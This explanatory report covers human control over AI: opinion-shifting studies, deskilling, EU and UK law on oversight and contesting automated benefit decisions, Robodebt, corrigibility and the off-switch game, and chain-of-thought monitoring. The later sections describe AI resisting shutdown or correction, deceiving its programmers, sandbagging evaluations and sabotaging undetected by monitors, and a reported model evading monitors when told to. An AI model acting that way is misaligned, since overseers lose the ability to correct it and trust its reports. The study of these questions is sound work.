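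In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted against their own values. They found no case of a user who had taken on value judgements that were not their own. They may have missed such cases, because they could see only one conversation at a time, and users whose values have changed are unlikely to complain, since they now judge by the new ones.

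Anthropic had an interest in low numbers, and its own model did the rating. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated every severe case as moderate could still pass that test. The researchers published their prompts, but outsiders can't rerun them on the private conversations. They also reported findings that are awkward for Anthropic. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average one, and such conversations seem to have become more common during 2025, though the researchers could not establish why.

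AI can also change people's opinions when somebody instructs it to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported a test of this in a June 2026 preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People rated their agreement with a British policy, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some talked to elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. The debaters then practised with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but they were still less persuasive than the AI. They matched it only when the researchers limited it to human speed and length, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 at once. In another experiment,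 AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

Someone who changes their mind about a policy after hearing new facts hasn't lost their values, and may be showing good judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured opinions right after one conversation. The AI's advantage seems to come from presenting more information than a person can in the same time. This matters for oversight because a listener can't check claims at that rate, just as reviewers can't keep up with AI-generated text. The researchers mention the danger that an AI system with harmful aims could persuade the people auditing it, but the people in their experiments were not auditors.

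There is good evidence that AI can shift opinions, and some evidence that people let it make personal decisions they later regret. It is plausible that people are also gradually losing their own values, but none of these studies followed users for long enough to test this.

### Skills people can afford to lose

People have always given up skills, and often became freer by doing so. Being unable to do long division doesn't put someone in another person's power. Hardly anyone can navigate by the stars, but travellers can go to more places with satellite navigation than with a sextant. Sharma and colleagues use the navigation example to argue that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values.

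This is a good answer to nostalgia about most skills, but not about those people need to supervise a machine. These skills matter if nobody would notice the machine's mistakes without them. A motorist whose navigation system takes her to the wrong town finds out when she arrives, even if she can't read a map. A shopkeeper who has forgotten long division can check the result on a second calculator, or see that £4,000 is too much for a bag of groceries. But if a doctor and an AI system both miss a growth, the patient may not find out for years.

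A skill can be unnecessary for one person and essential for another. A motorist doesn't need to know how to navigate by the stars, but a ship's officer might if the satellite receiver fails in mid-ocean. Not everyone has to keep a skill, as long as enough people do and some of them are in a position to act on what they notice.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* distinguishes generative AI from calculators, spreadsheets and search engines, which it says caused no comparable loss of knowledge. A student using a calculator still works out how to solve the problem, whereas generative AI can do that reasoning too. But the difference depends partly on how people use the tool, since a student could ask a chatbot only to check her sums.

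Keeping the skill won't always be enough. Bainbridge thought that when a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, nobody can check in real time whether it is following its rules, and people can judge only whether its decisions are acceptable. For such systems, being able to do the machine's job matters less than knowing what a good result looks like. In the benefits office, that means knowing who the benefit is for.

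### Practice, rotation and tools that ask first

Bainbridge's first remedy was to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Where that was impractical, she wanted them to practise on simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies rather than set responses. She found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them for intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point, arguing that training and procedures treat variation in how people work as a defect, although that variation is indispensable.

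Rotation means alternating between working with AI and working without it, and the Polish centres did something close to this by accident. After the AI arrived, the doctors did 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it, and their detection rate still fell. If AI was the cause, regular practice didn't prevent the fall, possibly because a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't learn of it. Bainbridge thought this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the people who rejected more wrong answers had received feedback on every puzzle.

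Each week, the benefits office could give each official ten old claims, already settled on appeal, to decide without the system, and then show them their results. The results would tell the office whether its officials were still good enough to review the system's decisions. Planting errors in the system's live output could also keep officials alert, but Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. Using old claims avoids this problem. New officials could spend their first months deciding claims unaided, so that they have a skill to maintain. Both measures take paid time, which the office bought the system to save.

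A tool that asks for the user's answer before giving its own would give the user practice on every case. It would also slow the work down, as reviewers who commit to a judgement first already find. Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decision themselves and then had to check the computer too. To save time, the tool could ask first on only one claim in ten, chosen at random. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes deliberate friction in AI tools for similar reasons, while *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes building up people's resistance in advance, as a vaccine does. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, it is still unknown whether teaching people how AI fails makes them more willing to say "I don't know".

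For personal decisions, a tool could ask what the user cares about before it suggests anything. But if users prefer conversations in which the AI decides for them, as the ratings of Claude suggest, companies competing for their approval have little reason to build such a tool. The benefits office can insist on one because it chooses the software its officials use, but nobody makes that choice for a woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband.

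## Legal duties of oversight and the right to contest a decision

The benefits office might decide that practice cases and careful review cost too much. The law can remove that choice by imposing duties on the organisations that build and use AI systems and giving rights to the people those systems affect. A duty of oversight can protect a claimant who never learns that his case went wrong. Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision before someone with the power to change it, gives claimants their own check on the office's power, which freedom as non-domination requires.

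### The AI Act's duties of oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. Some are components of regulated products, and the others are stand-alone systems used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A system that decides benefit claims is a stand-alone system.

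The rule for providers, the companies that develop these systems, appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch it for faults;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
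- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override or reverse its output;
- halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The triage software that restored its own ranking every ten minutes would break this rule, because the nurse could not really override it. But Article 14 doesn't specify how much time she should have, or protect her from a manager who dislikes changes. The European Commission's *Article 26* addresses her problem more directly. It requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. A nurse with ninety seconds per patient arguably lacks that support.

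Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and alert the authorities. They must also keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Neither article requires a person to approve every decision, so the department that let software set the order of the queue could comply if someone was able to step in.

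Article 14 sets its strictest rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can drop this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could deprive someone of their liberty.

None of these duties applies yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products (Data Protection Report, 2026). The EU's negotiators wanted the necessary standards to be in place first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

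Public authorities may have longer still. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use. A benefits office that installs its system in 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design could therefore run it until August 2030 without meeting either article.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person has at least the right to demand human intervention,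 give their point of view and contest the decision.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the right to contest an automated decision depends partly on whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a person who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA would not explain the score in detail and argued that it only produced a number, which its customers used to make decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have owed the applicant a proper explanation. The lender could have said that its staff made the decision, and it was unable to explain the score. SCHUFA could explain the score but would not have counted as having made a decision.

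The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between two organisations. Its effect on a single office where an official reviews every output is less clear. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. But frequent agreement doesn't prove that a person has stopped judging. The official who reviewed 1,000 claims in the earlier example left 961 decisions unchanged, although she formed a view on each one. A court would need to know what she does when the system is wrong.

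British data protection law similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Humans in the Loop*, from LOTI, an innovation body for London's councils, discussed this test when it was still in a bill. Parliament enacted the test in 2025 without settling exactly how much involvement is meaningful.

### Why a human's presence is not enough

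The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. It obliges countries that join to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life of an AI system. According to the convention's explanatory report, autonomy requires that people have control over the use and impact of AI in their lives, which is close to the claim that freedom depends on human control. Countries must also offer effective remedies and give people enough information to contest decisions that rest substantially on AI. But each country chooses how to do this and has considerable latitude in how it treats private companies, and the convention exempts national security. The UK has signed the convention but not ratified it (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

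*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls for ratification among other measures. The committee of MPs and peers held ten evidence sessions and heard of AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026). A reviewer has to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, who advises a British government department but was writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

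Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stronger GDPR safeguards, a dedicated AI law and an independent regulator. But Britain's data protection regulator told the committee that the privacy problems, though complex, were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

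The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reported that the government's reply in November committed it to neither the law nor the regulator. Around the same time, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reported Prime Minister Andy Burnham telling MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He was talking mainly about the most advanced AI, so he didn't contradict his ministers outright. But his statement gives no new right to someone whose benefit claim an AI system has refused.

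### One claimant's challenge

Suppose the benefits office is in the EU in 2031 and all these duties apply. The AI system refuses the claim of the man with the back injury because his clinic forgot to send its second letter, which would have shown that he still can't work.

He first needs to know that an AI system was involved, and Article 26 requires the office to tell him. Without notice, he might assume that an official had weighed all his medical evidence and found it insufficient, and give up.

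He then needs reasons he can use to contest the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles him to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Court of Justice gave some idea of what such an explanation should contain in a 2025 GDPR case. A customer had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The Court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A list of forty statistical weights would not help the claimant either. If the office tells him that it found no medical evidence dated after March, he can see that the second letter is missing.

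In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on hiring software that uses another company's general-purpose AI model. They found that the software's developer may not get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. The employer may then struggle to oversee the software, and the applicant suffers as a result.

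Once he has the letter, the claimant needs a reviewer who can change the result. She should read the file before she reads the system's refusal, and she should be able to phone the clinic. If she needs her manager's permission to override the software, he is in effect appealing to a manager he will never meet. The AI Act gives him no general right to have the decision reversed, so he has to rely on the GDPR and his country's law on appeals.

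If the reviewer reverses the refusal, the claimant needs the money he should have had. But if the appeal took six months and his landlord has evicted him, back pay won't get his flat back. Payments during the appeal might have prevented the eviction. The office should also check whether the clinic failed to send letters for anyone else.

He might also consider suing the supplier. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes that the EU abandoned a proposed law on liability for AI in 2025. A revised product liability law remains, and it eases the burden of proof when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove. But it covers injury and damage to property or data, so it would probably not help a man who has lost rent money.

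### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple automation rather than AI, shows what can happen when these steps fail. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where the records didn't match and people didn't supply other evidence, the scheme spread the annual figure evenly across the year and claimed back any benefits that seemed overpaid on that basis.

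If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights would give A$1,000 a fortnight. Even though she had reported her earnings correctly, she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits.

Some people did not receive notice of their debts because the letters went to old addresses. Deanna Amato, who later brought a test case, learned of her debt when the government took her tax refund. Early letters also left out the telephone number of the team that handled the cases. The government did not clearly tell people that the debts came from averaging, and many had to find payslips that were years old to disprove them.

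Some people did reach a reviewer with power over their case. From 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't normally publish decisions at that level, so the department could accept defeat in those cases and keep using the same method against everyone else.

The government conceded in Amato's case in November 2019 that her debt had no legal basis. A federal judge approved a class action settlement in 2021. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

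Avoiding this did not require a better algorithm, and having a person handle every case might not have been enough if staff had followed the same policy. The flaw was at least easy to explain once someone looked. If an opaque AI model had calculated the debts, Carney might have seen that a particular debt was wrong without being able to tell why, or how many others were wrong for the same reason.

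### Whether people can do what the law asks

The experiments on reviewers suggest that the law may require an ability people lack. Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but the clinicians in the knee trial were warned about relying on the AI and still followed some of its mistakes. Bauer adds that regulators can see that a deployer appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person is able to oversee the system.

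This is a strong criticism of checking compliance by paperwork. It is a weaker criticism of the duty itself, because Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible, and a regulator could ask for evidence that they have, such as counts of the errors reviewers correct and the errors they introduce. If people can't oversee a system well enough when it is used for a particular purpose, the natural conclusion is that they shouldn't use it for that purpose.

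Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, proposes that providers back their promises with money. The payment would have to be at least the client's loss divided by the chance of proving the failure. If a failure costs €10,000 and the client can prove it half the time, the provider would have to promise at least €20,000. But courts in some countries enforce only compensation for the actual loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted preserving human skill as a reason to enforce a larger payment. The proposal also leaves out benefits claimants, who have no contract with the provider.

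### Token reviewers

An organisation can also hire someone to click "accept" and then deny that its decisions are solely automated. Courts and regulators have anticipated this. Under the SCHUFA judgment, it matters how strongly a decision depends on a score, and the British test requires human involvement to be meaningful. According to Bauer, the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems similarly state that a system remains high-risk if the person added to it cannot in fact overturn its output.

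That deals with the token reviewer in principle, but a claimant still has to prove that his reviewer was a token one, and he can't see whether she spent ten minutes on his file or ten seconds. The office's records might show this if they include the time of each approval and someone asks for them before the office deletes them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should recognise different degrees of human involvement. This would help because a person who can only approve a finished result has much less influence than one who can question the system and ask it to try again.

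### The burden of complaining

People who are ill, poor or unsure of the language may be unable to use a right to contest a decision, and they are the people a benefits office mostly serves. Evidence to the Joint Committee suggested that people often don't know that AI played a part in a decision or that they can challenge it, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Those who do know may lack the information they need to succeed. If an AI system wrongly refuses benefits to 50 people and only ten appeal, 40 go without money they should have, even if every appeal succeeds.

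Abolishing the right would leave all 50 without it, so this is a reason not to rely on appeals alone. Duties of oversight protect people who never complain, and the office can use each successful appeal to find similar mistakes. Others can also help people contest decisions. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and Robodebt's victims got most of their money back through a test case and a class action rather than hundreds of thousands of separate appeals. That still took years, which is too long for people who need the money for food.

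### Laws written for systems that classify

Articles 14 and 22 fit a system that produces a score or recommendation that somebody then acts on. But an AI agent might read a claim, email the clinic, update the claimant's record, stop his payments and notify his landlord, all before an official looks at the case. It is hard to say which of these steps is the decision he has a right to contest. His lawyer would need something like the auditable record that Darapaneni and colleagues propose, which runs from the source data to the effects and has an entry each time one agent passes work to another.

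Existing law is of some help here. The AI Act classifies systems largely by what they are for, so an agent that decides benefit claims is high-risk too. The Society for Computers & Law reported that when Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK, the competition regulator declared that consumer law applied to it in full, and Meta made its terms fairer. These rules can make a company responsible for an agent's conduct, but they are less effective at giving an overseer control, because reversing an output doesn't necessarily undo an action. The official can restart the payments, but the landlord will still know what the email said.

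An office might also set up a general-purpose agent to decide claims instead of using a specialised product. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can itself become the provider. The office would then be responsible for designing effective oversight into a system it did not build, and would depend on the company that built it for much of the information it needed.

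## AI systems that can be monitored, corrected and switched off

The AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system, for example with a stop button. An ordinary program cannot interfere with its own stop button, but a more capable system might. Human control therefore depends on the system as well as on the people who supervise it.

### Why a system might resist correction

Suppose the city gives an AI agent the goal of clearing as many benefit claims as possible, and the agent always takes whatever action it expects to clear the most. If officials switch it off at noon, the afternoon's claims stay in the queue. The agent therefore has a reason to keep itself running, even though nobody gave it that goal.

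*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that the same reasoning applies to changes in a system's goal. The officials might realise that they should have asked for correct decisions rather than fast ones. But correct decisions take longer, so the change would look like a mistake by the standard of the agent's present goal, even if the agent understood exactly what the officials had meant. A capable agent might decide claims the way the officials wanted until it could prevent them from correcting it.

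Soares and colleagues call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system at least tolerates their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures or reports them, and it preserves people's ability to correct it and any new systems it builds. In 2015 programmers could stop a faulty system and change it. This becomes difficult when a system is capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown code or persuading people not to shut it down.

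Programmers could penalise an agent for deception and for blocking its shutdown button. But the agent would still benefit from misleading its programmers, so it would have a reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition of "deception" didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element. They wanted a system with no incentive to resist.

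### Paying a system to stop

One way to remove the incentive might be to reward the system for shutting down. Soares and colleagues set five conditions for a goal that includes such a reward:

- It gives the system a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
- It gives the system no reason to prevent people from pressing the button.
- It gives the system no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to.
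- It gives the system a reason to build other systems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, the system does its normal job.

The reward for shutting down is hard to set. Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing its work and 4 for shutting down on command, and there is an even chance that officials will press the shutdown button. Its expected score is 7. If it could give up 1 point to make sure that nobody pressed the button, it would score 9, so it has a reason to do that. If the reward for shutting down were 20, the agent would do best when officials pressed the button, and it might do something alarming to make them press it.

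A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but this balance is easily upset. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) points out that a system might find another use for the computing resources behind its shutdown button, and that even a tiny benefit from this use would make it avoid the button.

Later work suggests that the difficulty is general. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents which satisfy some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, or cause it to be pressed, even when this leaves them worse off. According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), no single reward function can meet all five conditions across a broad class of situations if the agent simply maximises its total reward.

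These results apply to particular kinds of agent, and researchers have proposed others. *Core Safety Values* proposes ranking several goals, so that the task reward decides only between options that meet the safety goals. Thornley has proposed agents with no preference between a longer and a shorter run, which would have no reason to give anything up to run longer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to alter any goal so that it meets four of the conditions, with an extension for the condition about building other systems. Developers could also train a system to defer and penalise it for avoiding shutdown, in the hope that deferring becomes a stable habit. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls corrigibility of this kind the strongest available reply to its own argument, but describes the design problem as unsolved.

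### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a system that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is, so it can learn from the person's decision to switch it off.

The system has a plan that would be worth *u* to the person. The person knows the value of *u*, but the system doesn't. The system can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide. Suppose an AI system in the benefits office is considering a new way to sort claims. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the plan being worth +10 to the official in charge, and 0.4 to it being worth −10.

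| The system's choice | Expected value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | E[*u*] | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to an official who always judges correctly | E[max(*u*, 0)] | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Deferring to the official is the best option because she will stop the plan if it would do harm and let it proceed otherwise. A system that is trying to help her therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, even if it is fairly confident in the plan.

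Now suppose the official makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*. She approves a good plan with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth 1, and the system would do better to act without asking. (In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which is kinder to human judgement than a flat error rate.)

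A system that is certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring to an official. If it is sure that the plan is worth +10, acting gives 10 and deferring gives 10 × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the chance that the official wrongly blocks the plan. Deferring is therefore worse unless she never makes that mistake, in which case the two are equal. Not deferring may be right in some cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

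The result is less comfortable for an official, though. If the system's chance *p* of being right about the plan is at least a half, deferring to her is worthwhile only while her chance of error, *e*, is less than the system's, 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.95, she has to be wrong less than one time in twenty.

The same problem arises when officials review decisions. An official who adds almost as many errors as she corrects gives the system very little reason to defer to her, and if the system improves while she doesn't, it will serve claimants better by bypassing her. In the game, then, people keep control only as long as they judge well enough. Anyone who thinks freedom requires the power to overrule even a system that is usually right needs a system that accepts correction for some reason other than the quality of people's judgment.

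Designers can't solve this by making the system permanently uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty strengthens the incentive to defer but makes the system less useful, and that the loss grows when the system has more options.

### Criticisms of the game

Later papers have supported the basic result within the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended it to any beliefs the system might have and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirmed that if people are imperfect judges, a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. Most critics have instead questioned the model's assumptions.

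A system that asks a human before acting has to understand the answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, that wants to book a hotel for Alice and thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. But if Rob mishears her yes or no more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better. Neth adds that a system might not value learning at all. For example, one that gives special weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading.

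The game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has obtained some code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is old or new, while the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

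| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So the assistant does best by sometimes bypassing the user, even though the user is perfectly rational and the two share the same interests. Garber and colleagues also found that telling the user more, or letting the two exchange a limited amount of information, can make the assistant defer less. It can always defer to someone who knows everything it knows, but people will seldom be in that position with a very capable system.

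Deferring may also be slow, and the original result requires that asking not reduce the payoff. In the benefits example, a system facing a perfect official would stop asking if the delay reduced the payoff by more than 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that if the system can find out what people want in some other way, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to, and then decide for itself.

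Carey's criticism is the most damaging because it concerns the situation off switches are meant for. The game assumes that the programmers have correctly described how the system should learn what people want. In one of his examples, there is a one in ten chance that they have written a plus sign instead of a minus, and half of these errors cause a loss of 50. A faulty system ignores the order to stop because it calculates that carrying on is best. Averaged over all cases, the loss is 2.5, which is more than the system could gain by working properly.

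Soares and colleagues raised a similar doubt before the game existed. They imagined a system that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and keep learning about that, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it would have no doubt about its goal.

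When Carey hard-coded the system to obey a shutdown order, the person could gain 0.9 on average despite the possible fault. The loss returned if the system could avoid reaching the point where someone could give the order. He concludes that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, such as one small component that engineers have checked, rather than on the whole goal being right. *Corrigibility Transformation* similarly objects that the game assumes a system that already tries to serve a person's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

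### Reading a model's reasoning

Even a system that always obeyed would need someone to tell it when to stop. In the off-switch game, an official who cannot see what the system is doing makes more mistakes, which gives the system less reason to defer to her. She therefore depends on the system's monitorability, which is how well people can tell what it is doing and why from the working it shows.

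The main thing people can read when monitoring a language model is its "chain of thought", the text it writes while working towards an answer. For example, a system might write that it found no letter from a man's clinic and would treat him as fit for work, and then refuse his benefit claim. Anyone who read this would know to phone the clinic. There are far too many of these texts for people to read, so developers also use other AI models to read them.

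A model's written chain of thought can be misleading, but a model that needs it to work through a long problem will have trouble hiding all its steps. In 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues helped write a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is fragile partly because models may become better at controlling what they write, and could then leave out what a monitor is looking for. Developers may also build models that reason less in words. A "looped transformer", for example, passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times before it produces the next piece of text, so it can do more of its reasoning in a form that nobody can read.

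### OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its documentation describes "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast reported that Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought, scoring 60.9% compared with 16.1% for Sol.

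OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes carry out certain acts of sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and inferred from this that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

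Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that it can but provide little evidence of how often it would do so without being told. The company says Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning it more reliably behaves as intended. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

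The drop in flags and the fall in monitorability are hard to interpret together. If the flags depended partly on reading the model's reasoning, a model whose reasoning was harder to read would be flagged less often even if it behaved no better. OpenAI has an interest in reporting fewer flags but not in reporting lower monitorability, so the fall in monitorability is easier to believe without an outside check.

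OpenAI says that keeping the chain of thought monitorable is a core goal of its research, yet it released a model that did worse on this measure. It also published the result and extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all outside use in which Astra operates software tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It accepted that it needs ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

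Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, a design that Forkast links to the model's less legible reasoning. Several safety experts in a Fortune article (2026) were more worried that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Such a standard could make monitorability a condition for releasing more capable models.

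### How serious the danger is

António Guterres announced the members of the UN's scientific panel in February 2026 and said the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to SpaceDaily. In July the panel reported that reliable methods for this were still lacking. It said there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions, and that cases of agents violating them were accumulating.

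In the laboratory, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, according to the United Nations panel. Researchers are still developing tests of this behaviour, including *ShutdownMod* (2026).

Good results in such tests may not be reliable, because leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them and can produce misleading results. The panel concludes that safety evaluations will remain open to manipulation until there is a reliable way to detect a model that is hiding its abilities or intentions. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reports that the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that such harm is likely, and the panel did not estimate its probability.

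Some people think the danger is overstated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the view that an AI system has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to preserve itself. The agent with the backlog of claims is a counterexample, but it pursued one fixed goal at every step. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising a goal in this way. He also points to philosophers who have criticised both the argument that most goals give a system reason to protect itself and the wider claim that AI threatens human existence.

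This is a fair objection to predictions that rest only on the theory. But it also undermines the reassuring result of the off-switch game, which assumes the same kind of agent. And it is no reason to dismiss the laboratory findings or the 2026 incidents with AI agents, since a model can learn to evade controls in training without perfectly maximising anything. The evidence supports treating resistance to control as a real fault in some systems, but it doesn't show that every advanced system will have it.

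### Obedient systems and their owners

Suppose researchers succeed, and the benefits office gets a system completely open to correction. The mayor tells it to delay claims from districts that voted against her. It does so, reports the delays honestly, and accepts every adjustment she makes. The system is fully under control, but claimants in those districts are subject to the mayor's will and have a more efficient administration working against them.

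Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target for safety than specifying everything people value. This neutrality is useful because people who disagree about politics or religion can all want a system they can correct. It also means corrigibility does not protect against whoever does the correcting. The UN panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries could enable "authoritarian capture".

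The person using a system may not be the one who controls it. Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. A man who asks a chatbot to help with his appeal can correct the letter it drafts, but the company that made the chatbot can retrain it to discourage appeals. The chatbot would still be corrigible under this definition, even though the man would have no say in the change.

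A system could refuse some orders without resisting correction. If it declined to delay the claims but still let the mayor switch it off, it would not have taken power from anyone, and she would have to find people willing to delay them. But if she can also retrain the system, she can train the refusal out of it, and if it resists the retraining, it has started to decide for itself which humans to obey.

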